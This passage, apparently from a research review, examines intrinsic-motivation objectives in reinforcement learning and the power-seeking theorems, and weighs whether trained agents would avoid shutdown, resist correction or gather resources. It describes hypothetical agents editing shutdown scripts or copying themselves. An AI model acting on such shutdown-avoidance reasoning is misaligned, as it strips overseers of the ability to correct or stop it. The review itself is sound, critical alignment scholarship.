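*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the trap as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. More experience can remove uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world. An obvious remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error, since an agent can't get better at predicting a random TV. Whether this works depends on the implementation. In the experiments of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), agents rewarded for raw error failed completely when some cells of a grid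 were random, and an early refinement from 1991 still did slightly worse than random exploration.

Recent agents vary in how strongly noise attracts them. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that had a novelty bonus with one that practiced reaching a goal. The novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the noisy TV, but its success rate fell only slightly more, by about 11% compared with 8%. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) explored every cell of a large grid despite a noisy region. The prediction that curious agents get stuck at noisy TVs therefore applies only to particular formulas for curiosity.

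### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did the opposite and rewarded agents for avoiding surprise, citing Friston's free energy principle as an inspiration. The reward at each step is

r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ)

where p is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. A simple model of a Tetris board treats each cell separately. If a cell has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty adds ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward, and finding it full adds ln 0.1, or −2.30. The same board can earn different rewards depending on what came before it, so the policy also receives the current settings of the model and the number of steps so far.

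The agent can't get a high total by avoiding every surprising moment. In one simulated house, enemies chase the agent until it finds a door to a safe room, and the doors move between episodes. Searching for the door is surprising at first, but the safe room is very predictable afterwards. The best policies searched for the door despite the early surprise, though the agent discovered them only with an added bonus for exploration.

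In Tetris, the surprise-minimizing agent learned near-perfect play without seeing the score. New blocks arrive whatever the player does, but clearing rows keeps the board looking the same. Surprise-minimizing agents also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off the cliff, and they got worse at Tetris and Doom as training went on. In Tetris, they built increasingly varied piles of blocks.

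### How much the environment predicts

These experiments give reason to doubt simple inferences from competent behavior to a general principle. Seeking surprise leads to good play in Mario, where the new scenery is past the obstacles, but so does avoiding surprise in Tetris, where disorder builds up on its own. Predicting whether either objective will produce skill requires knowing how the environment generates surprise.

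The two objectives aren't exact opposites, because they compare events with different histories. Berseth and colleagues measured surprise against the current episode, while curiosity methods usually measure it against everything the agent has experienced in training. A quiet room the agent has never visited can satisfy both. Combining the two objectives helped a humanoid stay on a treadmill longer.

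Berseth and colleagues proposed a way to tell which objective suits an environment. They trained a novelty-seeking agent and a surprise-minimizing agent, and measured how much the entropy of the states each visited differed from that of a random agent. If the two differences add up to a negative number, agents can lower entropy in that environment more than they can raise it.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent minus random | Surprise-minimizing agent minus random | Sum |
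|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The researchers expected surprise minimization to work well where the sum is clearly negative and poorly in most Atari games. They based this forecast on measuring the game with agents already trained on both objectives, not on a principle of intelligence. They had also chosen their main test environments for their instability.

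### Switching between the two

If the environment decides which objective works, an agent might do better by choosing for itself. Two earlier methods alternated between seeking and avoiding surprise on a fixed schedule. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent pick one objective at the start of each episode, based on how well each had worked before. The feedback for a choice was

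f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states visited in the episode and H_random is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. If random play has an entropy of 10, an agent that raises it to 12 gets 0.2 and an agent that lowers it to 5 gets 0.5. The method therefore favors whichever direction the agent can push entropy further.

In a maze, this agent learned to seek surprise and found the goal. In Tetris, it learned to avoid surprise and survived. In a third game, it earned points, which it never saw, for catching butterflies that flew around at random. On a large map with few butterflies, catching them lowered entropy a great deal, so the agent caught most of them. When butterflies were dense, even a random agent caught many, and the adaptive agent could change entropy more by avoiding them. It learned to avoid them and scored badly.

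The agent had found the direction in which it had the most control, which isn't always the useful one. In simplified Atari games, it matched a score-trained agent in Freeway but not in Space Invaders, where the score-trained agent visited states with about the same entropy as a random agent. By Berseth and colleagues' measure, the full version of Space Invaders was among the games that suit surprise minimization. Evidently, lowering entropy doesn't always earn points, even in a game where there is room to lower it.

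### Agents trained on empowerment

Results for empowerment depend just as much on the setting. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, put agents in a small world with deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent rewarded for information gain explored the most but often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded with the sum of the two explored most of the world and died less often than the information-gain agent. In later tests with ordinary rewards, practice with novelty or information gain helped more in predictable worlds, and practice with empowerment helped more in random ones.

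*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's empowerment in a state from the number of skills it can carry out there with recognizably different results. A second policy then steers the agent toward states where this number is high. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, these agents gathered resources, made tools and built houses at night when enemies appeared.

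Advocates of empowerment had long predicted these behaviors. But the researchers calculated empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because they didn't want agents to seek control over their own hunger or health, which might include learning how to get hurt. Defined this way, empowerment is almost the same objective as gathering resources. Building a house is more impressive, because a house isn't part of the inventory.

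In the largest recent comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 24 objectives and tested how useful the resulting experience was for later tasks. Curiosity methods were the strongest group overall, but no single objective was best everywhere. Methods related to empowerment did poorly when the agents had to learn from images, perhaps because mutual information is hard to estimate from them. On simulated robots, when agents learned from joint positions, many methods matched an agent trained on the task. In a fast version of Crafter, when agents learned from images, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance.

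If maximizing one of these quantities were enough to produce intelligence, agents that maximize it directly should be capable in most environments, and so far they aren't. This doesn't settle whether agents trained for other rewards end up with more of that quantity.

### Measuring agents trained for something else

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) is the most direct test of these objectives. Matusch, Ba and Hafner recorded seven agents in three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and five of those agents in Minecraft, for a total of 2.1 billion steps. One agent did nothing and one acted at random. Another, called PPO after its training algorithm, learned from the task reward alone. The other four each used one of two curiosity methods, with or without the task reward.

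The researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, so that they could count how often each image followed each action. From these counts, they calculated three quantities for each agent:

- input entropy, which is high if the agent saw many different images about equally often
- information gain, which measures how much the agent could have learned about what follows what
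- one-step effective empowerment, with the next image as the later state

They also measured similarity to human play by dividing the number of images that both the agent and human players saw by the number that either saw.

Across all 26 combinations of agent and game, input entropy correlated at 0.54 with task reward and at 0.89 with similarity to human play. The figures were 0.49 and 0.79 for information gain, and 0.41 and 0.66 for empowerment. Task reward correlated at only 0.67 with similarity to human play. Matusch and colleagues conclude that these objectives may be a better guide than task rewards for building agents that play like people.

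The correlations with reward are less solid than they look. The agent that did nothing has the lowest value on almost every measure, which makes the measures appear to rise together. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published values gives a different picture:

| Game | Input entropy and reward: all agents | Without the idle agent | Empowerment and reward: all agents | Without the idle agent |
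|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.48 | −0.32 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

These numbers are imprecise because there were only six or seven agents per game. But among agents that do something, neither quantity is reliably associated with a higher score.

Most of these agents also had curiosity built in, so the useful comparison for a forecast about reward training is PPO against the random agent, in the two games where PPO learned to score. In Breakout, PPO earned eight times as much reward as the random agent but had less empowerment (0.35 compared with 0.40). In Seaquest, it earned five times as much and had more empowerment (0.87 compared with 0.61). PPO's input entropy was nearly twice the random agent's in Breakout and about the same in Seaquest. The Breakout result is evidence against the idea that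 reward training generally raises effective empowerment. It is only weak evidence against Klyubin and colleagues' hypothesis, because effective empowerment is a poor test of that hypothesis.

The choice of estimator can even reverse a result. When Matusch and colleagues calculated information gain from every transition instead of only from distinct ones, its correlation with reward went from 0.49 to −0.44. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares maps of empowerment from four earlier estimators. One gave nearly every state the maximum value, and another had almost no upper limit. Different measures can also give opposite results for language-model agents. In the customer-service tests by Song and colleagues, reward had a correlation of 0.71 with effective empowerment and −0.71 with the entropy of the states visited, though from only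 six data points.

### People and agents in Crafter

In a follow-up better suited to the question, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated aim. They also trained agents with rewards for novelty, entropy, or achievements such as making a tool. People who reached more achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain showed no such relationship, perhaps because players can gain a lot of it by trying many actions that do nothing.

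The agent trained on achievements ended up with about as much entropy and empowerment as the novelty-seeking agent, and more of both than the agent trained on entropy. Its empowerment rose steadily during training, although its reward did not include empowerment. On its face, this is what an empowerment principle would predict.

Two features of the study make that result easier to get. In Crafter, every meaningful change that a player can control counts as an achievement, so rewarding achievements is almost the same as rewarding control. Lidayan and colleagues also added up empowerment over all states. They used only the transitions each player had experienced and assumed that untried actions had random results. An agent's total therefore tends to rise as it tries more things, even if it doesn't prefer states that offer more options.

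## The power-seeking theorems

An agent trained only to score well in a game may still have a reason to keep its options open, because options often help it score. This idea began as an informal argument. The power-seeking theorems make it precise by counting the goals that would give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. On this account, a system with goals will try to improve itself, protect itself and its goals, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their own goals.

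The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word "drive" wrongly suggested an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) instead states the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad disputes the inference from the first claim to the second. Bostrom's five candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake usually has a reason to survive if its goal extends into the future, because it can do more for that goal by being around.

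Bostrom also listed exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. More intelligence is not always useful either. An agent with reliable advisers may not need it, and the sea squirt digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock. Bostrom also did not think that convergence would make particular actions easy to predict. The thesis suggests that the arithmetic agent has a reason to avoid an early shutdown, but not whether it would edit the script, copy itself elsewhere or ask the user for more time.

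### Power as average success

How wide is "a wide range of goals"? Turner and colleagues answer with a definition of power and a way to count goals. They treat an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could get from state s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. A reward of r at every later step adds up to a discounted total of r × γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

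Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent can never leave a terminal state, so it receives the same reward there forever. The POWER of that state is therefore the average of one random number, or 1/2. Being switched off is usually modeled as a terminal state.

Now suppose the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there. It will choose the state with the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below x is x², so the average of the higher one is ∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1), or 0.75 for three states and 0.99 for ninety-nine.

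The agent's POWER depends partly on being able to stay in the second state. If it had to come back after each visit, it could get that state's reward only on every other step, even when that reward was the higher one. A very patient agent's POWER would then fall to 7/12, or about 0.58.

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the distribution rewarded only being off, the off state would have a POWER of 1, the highest possible. To say that being off generally leaves an agent with less power, Turner and colleagues need a claim that covers many distributions.

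### Counting goals in Pac-Man

They get one by shuffling rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions of it that result from changing which states get which rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he can finish the game with either a cherry or an apple. Three different values, such as 10, 5 and 0, can go to these three outcomes in six ways:

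| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six arrangements. The proof works for any three distinct values. If death is best in an arrangement, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. Repeating a swap restores the original, so the same swap can't turn two different arrangements into the same one. Each arrangement that favors death can therefore be matched with two that favor survival, and no two share a match. With k ways to survive instead of two, the ratio of arrangements favoring survival to those favoring death is at least k to 1.

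The formal definition of "most" compares two quantities, f and g, that depend on the reward function. The statement f ≥ g holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions of the reward function have f > g as have f < g. "Most" can therefore mean an even split, so the theorems use an additional condition to show that the versions with f > g outnumber those with f < g in at least some orbits.

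### The theorem on average reward

Pac-Man's outcomes are single states, but an agent might also settle into a loop. For any policy, let d(s′) be the long-run share of time the agent spends in state s′. The policy's average reward is then Σ d(s′)R(s′). The full list of these shares is the policy's long-run pattern. If the agent has been switched off, the pattern is 100% in the off state and 0% in every other state.

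Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could reach from its current state. The main theorem gives conditions under which

P(D) ≥ P(D′) for most reward functions,

where P(D) is 1 if at least one policy with the highest possible average reward settles into a pattern in D, and 0 otherwise. In words, ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least as many versions of a reward function as ending up in the smaller one. The conditions are demanding:

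- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see the full state.
- The agent's policy is optimal, as if it knew exactly how the environment worked.
- The agent maximizes average reward without discounting, so rewards on the way to its final pattern make no difference.
- D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D.
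- Any other pattern that could be uniquely best involves none of the states in D or D′.

A corollary covers shutdown. If the agent could stay in at least one state besides "off", then ending up in a state other than "off" is optimal for most reward functions, and with two such states the advantage is strict. Suppose the arithmetic agent could stay in any of 99 states besides "off", and all 100 states have different rewards. "Off" has the highest reward in only 1% of the possible arrangements of those rewards.

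The same corollary applies to any other single state where an agent could stay. For example, a robot that can stop anywhere in a room tends not to end up at the exact center. The robot can still pass through the center, but an agent can never leave the off state, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up elsewhere.

The corollary doesn't cover an agent that can only delay its shutdown. If every policy eventually leads to the same off state, all policies have the same long-run average reward. Many training episodes end on schedule, and the same is true of them unless different endings count as different states.

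*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's explanation of the theory for a wider audience, uses tic-tac-toe to show why prolonging a game can be worthwhile. In one position, a single move keeps five final boards available, while every other move ends the game. If the final boards are given random rewards, regardless of who wins, the move that continues the game is optimal for half of all goals when the agent is patient enough, and each of the other moves is optimal for only 10%.

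In another of Turner's examples, an agent can eat candy now, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. It stays with whatever it chooses. If it cares only about the next step, candy and waiting are each optimal for half of all goals. If it cares almost entirely about the distant future, waiting is optimal for two thirds of them. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that covers every discount factor, but its symmetry condition is much stricter. The paths available after one action must contain a step-by-step copy of the paths available after the other.

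The theorem doesn't cover whether agents would seize resources from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in their environment, but they acknowledge that they haven't yet formally described when seeking POWER takes power from others.

### "Most" is a count, not a probability

The theorem weights every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers choose among them. A developer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can choose a reward function in which shutting down on request scores highest. If nine out of ten developers did this successfully, nine out of ten optimal agents would shut down, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues note that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that avoiding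 the versions that reward harmful power-seeking may be hard.

Shuffling also destroys whatever made a reward function sensible. A function that gives one point for each screen showing a correct answer is in the same orbit as functions that give points to equally many screens chosen without any pattern. Almost all functions in a large orbit have no such pattern, and they count toward "most" even though nobody would train an agent on them.

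*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that includes both sets of theorems, goes further in its abstract, suggesting that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with ours. Deriving that probability from the theorems requires a further premise about how likely an agent is to end up with each goal. Turner has since become more critical of applying the optimal-policy results to trained agents, and in 2023 he added a note to his explanation calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment."

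### Choosers that aren't optimal

By then, he and Tadepalli had dropped the requirement of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a list of utilities, and chooses an outcome. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that it chooses an outcome in set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that

whenever f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

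The same swap turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. The counting argument from Pac-Man then shows that B is at least as likely as A for most settings. If n different permutations have this effect and never produce the same setting twice, the settings that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to 1.

A Pac-Man who always picks the outcome with the lowest utility is retargetable. He dies in the two arrangements that give death the lowest value and survives in the other four, the same split as for a perfect maximizer. A Pac-Man whose setting is a number from 1 to 6, and who dies only when it is 1, is also retargetable. But a Pac-Man who always chooses death isn't retargetable from death to survival, because changing his utilities doesn't affect what he does.

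The technical meaning of retargetability is looser than the everyday one. A Pac-Man agent that always chose the cherry would also count as retargetable from death to survival, because no setting makes it prefer death, even though nobody could redirect it to the apple. Retargetability in this sense therefore doesn't show that an agent responds to the goals its designers give it.

For a trained agent, θ can be the reward function used in training, and f describes the resulting policy. Instead of assuming that the policy is optimal, researchers could investigate whether swapping which outcomes are rewarded would lead training to produce a policy that swaps its outcomes accordingly. "Most" still gives equal weight to every permitted setting of θ.

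### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. At the start, the player can move left, right, up or down, or jump. A procedure that picks the first action with the highest reward will choose something other than "down" for at least four times as many settings as it chooses "down".

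But suppose every first action except "down" were fatal. The same procedure would now kill the player for most settings, while a procedure that compared final outcomes would tend to choose "down" and survive. The prediction reverses depending on whether rewards attach to actions or to outcomes. To apply the theorem to a language-model agent, we therefore need to know whether changing the reward would retarget the agent's next command or the eventual state of the computer.

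The argument about outcomes starts with an ideal planner that gets a reward for whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because there are more rooms, scores and combinations of items. The planner therefore leaves the room under most reward functions. If there were ten times as many screens outside, at least ten times as many reward functions would lead it to leave as to stay.

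Turner and Tadepalli then turn to reinforcement learning, where the reward is a fixed number of points for each item the player holds at the end. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. An algorithm that could find a sword a few rooms away would be more retargetable. If its policy stayed in the first room with the key, the key would have to be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two rewards would send the policy out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better than DQN, to be more retargetable still. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more capable, and will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

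They did not train an agent to check this. The argument rests on what DQN could already do and on proofs about simplified versions of the game. One step is also odd, because their list of possible final inventories includes one with both a sword and a key. An optimal agent would leave the room to get both as long as each had some value, regardless of which was worth more.

The prediction is plausible, but confirming it would be weak evidence of a general tendency toward power. Good players leave the first room because most of the points are elsewhere, so anyone who thinks training teaches agents to collect points would make the same prediction. Training both algorithms under every arrangement of the item rewards and counting how many of the resulting policies left the room would at least have tested the link between exploration and retargetability.

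### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits decision problems better than empowerment, partly because empowerment can depend on an arbitrary horizon. For example, suppose an agent starts in a hallway with two rooms and has to return to the hallway after each visit. Its empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, since it could end up in either room, and 0 for an even number, since it must be back in the hallway. Empowerment therefore never converges as the horizon grows. For a very patient agent, POWER is 7/12, as in the earlier case of visits to a second state.

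Their other example concerns choices along the way. Suppose the agent enters one of two corridors and then one of two rooms, where it stays. In one building, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side. In the other, both corridors lead to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit in either building at every horizon, because the agent can always choose between two places to end up. But if the left corridor and the right room each carry a reward, only the second building lets the agent collect both. With random rewards and γ = ½, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

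This second disagreement comes from comparing only final states. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could count whole paths instead, which would give 1 bit for the first building and 2 bits for the second. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a path-based version and still finds a gap between influence and success. The paper compares empowerment with a measure developed by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, which differs from POWER. For each goal on a list, their measure takes the probability that a person would achieve it if they tried, and combines these probabilities into one score.

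The main result is a chain of inequalities. A person's goal-achievement score sets a minimum on how much information their path contains about their goal. That information can't exceed the information their actions carry into the path, which can't exceed their empowerment. Being able to achieve many goals therefore guarantees some empowerment, but not the other way around.

A robot that maximizes a person's empowerment can leave them unable to achieve their goal. In one example, a person has three steps and one of four goals, and a robot decides which controls work. If the robot activates only a board of seven switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. That makes 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, but none of the goals is achievable. If the robot activates the goals instead, the person can achieve whichever goal they have, but there are only 13 possible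 paths, or 3.70 bits, so a robot maximizing empowerment would choose the switches.

POWER doesn't automatically avoid this problem. If every arrangement of the switches gets its own random reward, a patient person at the board can choose the best of 128 arrangements, so their POWER is 128/129, or 0.99. With the goals active, they can choose among the four goals and staying where they are, so their POWER is 5/6, or 0.83. POWER is higher with the goals active only if the reward functions ignore the switches. So both measures depend on a decision about which differences between states matter.

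The two kinds of measure often agree in less contrived settings. In 1,000 simulated environments with 50 states each, the rank correlation between empowerment and the minimum derived from goal achievement averaged 0.58. Every outcome in these simulations was a possible goal, so no irrelevant switches could make the measures disagree.

For language-model agents, transcripts are a problem for POWER as well as for empowerment. If the state includes a log of every command so far, and each log gets its own random reward, an agent with an administrator's password has no more POWER than one without it.

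### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not tend to seek POWER in every environment, so the tendency is not true by definition. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or northeast to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north is optimal for only a third of goals, while going northeast is optimal for two thirds.

The same numbers arise in a small building where an agent can go north to a lounge or northeast to a junction. It can stay in the lounge or continue to the junction, which leads to two rooms where it can also stay. If the agent is very patient, its POWER is 3/4 at the lounge, where it has three places to end up, and 2/3 at the junction, where it has two. But the lounge has the highest reward of the three places in only a third of cases. In the others, the agent does better to go straight to the junction, because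 stopping in the lounge means reaching the room it prefers one step later.

The lounge keeps one extra option open, but most agents have no use for it. Turner's explanation describes an even more lopsided case, in which one path leads to a dead end and the other to a further choice. With rewards skewed toward high values and one particular discount factor, about 91% of goals favor the dead end. The main theorem avoids such cases because it concerns where agents end up. It predicts which way an agent will turn at a fork only if the branches lead to separate sets of final patterns.

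*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more abstract framework to defend the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But it also proves that neither power nor any other such goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that an agent would benefit from power doesn't always tell us which of two options it should choose. The paper argues that instrumental convergence will predict behavior better if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

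POWER can also overstate what a real agent can do. A ticket buyer doesn't have the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which averages over the policies an agent could actually come up with. In their example, the left branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform random rewards, an agent scores 1/2 at the start, when it acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 if it knows about all five. Standard POWER is higher on the right because more outcomes are there, but an agent that has found only the easy ones has more choice on the left.

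## From most reward functions to the policy that training produces

The theorems count reward functions, but a training run produces one policy. Anyone who wants to forecast that policy's behavior from the count has to assume several things about the policy and the situation it will face. For shutdown, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The agent has a goal, meaning that it ranks possible outcomes and acts on the ranking.
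2. Training picks the goal roughly as the theorems count goals, so a tendency that most goals share is one the agent probably has.
3. The agent plans well enough to see that a shutdown would get in its way, and to find a way around it.
4. The situation has the structure the theorems require, with more places to end up if the agent stays on.
5. The agent cares about a distant enough future for those places to matter.

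If all five premises hold, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. The theorems justify this inference, but they aren't evidence that the premises are true.

### Does training give a policy a goal?

The original theorem concerns policies that are optimal for a reward function. Applying it directly to a trained agent assumes that the agent's goal is the training reward, which Turner now considers a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, notes that Turner's argument against this assumption also applies to his own theorems.

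The argument starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an update changes the network's weights w by

Δw ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, R is the reward that followed, and b is the average reward. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Reward therefore sets the size and sign of the update, but the formula doesn't require the network to represent or want reward. If the arithmetic agent double-checks a subtraction and gets the right answer, the update strengthens whatever led it to double-check. A thought like "this will earn a reward" gets stronger only if the network already has such thoughts and they contributed to the action.

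Selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything else that always accompanied reward, such as writing correct digits. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many people choose not to have children. Turner has since accepted that language models are a harder case for this argument, because a pretrained model may already produce reasoning about reward, which training could then strengthen.

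He now also thinks both sets of power-seeking theorems are counting arguments that provide little evidence about what training produces. He still thinks the later theorems, about retargetable choosers, are informative about agents that choose actions to bring about particular outcomes.

That leaves room for a weaker version of the first premise, in which the agent has some goal other than reward and most such goals might still favor staying on. Belrose and Pope reject this version too in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). In their view, a network learns many habits that different contexts activate, and people call something its "goal" when one simple aim happens to summarize the resulting behavior. Counting goals makes more sense if a network has a separate slot for its goal, so that changing the contents redirects everything else. They think training is unlikely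 to produce such a slot, because a network specialized for its task usually performs better than one that stays ready to pursue any goal.

They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Suppose a hospital's software uses a language model to generate N possible surgical plans, estimates the chance that each would lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N were very large, the software would probably pick a plan whose risk is underestimated, such as cleaning the operating room forever. It would not blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery.

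This example shows that an internal score need not become a goal, but Belrose and Pope's design is very simple. A language-model agent's instructions are closer to a goal slot. A user can replace "solve these problems" with "book a flight", and the same network will plan for the new task. This makes the first premise more plausible for language-model agents than for game-playing networks. But it weakens the second premise, because users don't choose instructions by shuffling rewards.

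Following instructions is also rarely an agent's only goal. The forecast needs a claim about everything the agent cares about and how much it cares about each thing, as Thorstad's bank-robbery example illustrates.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, make the most direct attempt to extend the theorems to training. They assume the agent learns a goal, but not necessarily the one its developers rewarded. They count only the *training-compatible* goals, the reward functions for which the agent's actions during training were the best available.

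Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end required the same actions. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Suppose a trained agent enters a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Training never visited these states, so it placed no limits on the rewards that a goal assigns to them. Swapping the rewards of two such states therefore turns one goal that is compatible with training into another.

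The proof swaps the reward for being off with the reward for a *recurrent* state, meaning one that the agent can be sure of revisiting. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted:

V = average of Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × [1 if the agent is in the state at step t, otherwise 0]

In this model, the agent collects the off state's reward only once, on arrival. Suppose V is greater than 1 and shutting down is best. The off state's reward must then be higher than the recurrent state's, or the agent would do better to keep revisiting the recurrent state. After the swap, the recurrent state has the higher reward and the agent can collect it more than once, so shutting down is no longer best.

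For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can go straight to the recurrent state and stay there, so V = 10. If being off is worth 12 points and each visit to the recurrent state is worth 1, staying on is worth 10 points, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, staying on is worth 120 points and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent stays on.

With n suitable recurrent states, the matching argument from Pac-Man shows that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown. This lower bound is 50% for n = 1, 90% for n = 9 and 99% for n = 99.

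The list of assumptions is long:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training draws that goal at random from the compatible ones, with equal probability.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training.

Krakovna and Kramar describe these as simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. Two of them affect the result more than a reader might expect.

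One is the rule that rewards are never negative. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which gives a reward once, or stay in a single other state, which gives a reward at every step, with γ = 0.9. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, staying on is better 95% of the time, because shutting down is better only if its reward is more than ten times the other. But if both are random numbers between −1 and 0, every step spent on adds a negative reward, and shutting down is better 95% of the time. If being off gave its reward at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, each option would be better half the time in both cases. The forecast can thus depend on how the modeler scores being off.

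The rule about familiar states excludes a natural case, in which the arithmetic agent disables its script and goes back to solving problems, as it did throughout training. Training has constrained the rewards for those states, so the proof can't swap them freely. The rule would hold if the shutdown message stayed in the agent's transcript and every later transcript counted as a new state, but then the result would depend on treating another arithmetic problem as a new situation.

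The agent must also have been unable to reach the new states during training. Otherwise, a goal that placed a very high reward on one of them would be incompatible with what the agent did, because an agent with that goal would have gone there.

### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Turning a count of reward functions into a forecast depends mostly on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce every compatible goal. CoinRun is evidence against that assumption. If it were true, the rewards on the altered levels would be arbitrary, and most agents would head for arbitrary places. The actual agent went to the end of the level, which is one of the first alternative goals a person would think of.

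The agent was also easy to correct. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. An enormous number of strange goals would also have fit the new training data, but the agent learned to seek the coin.

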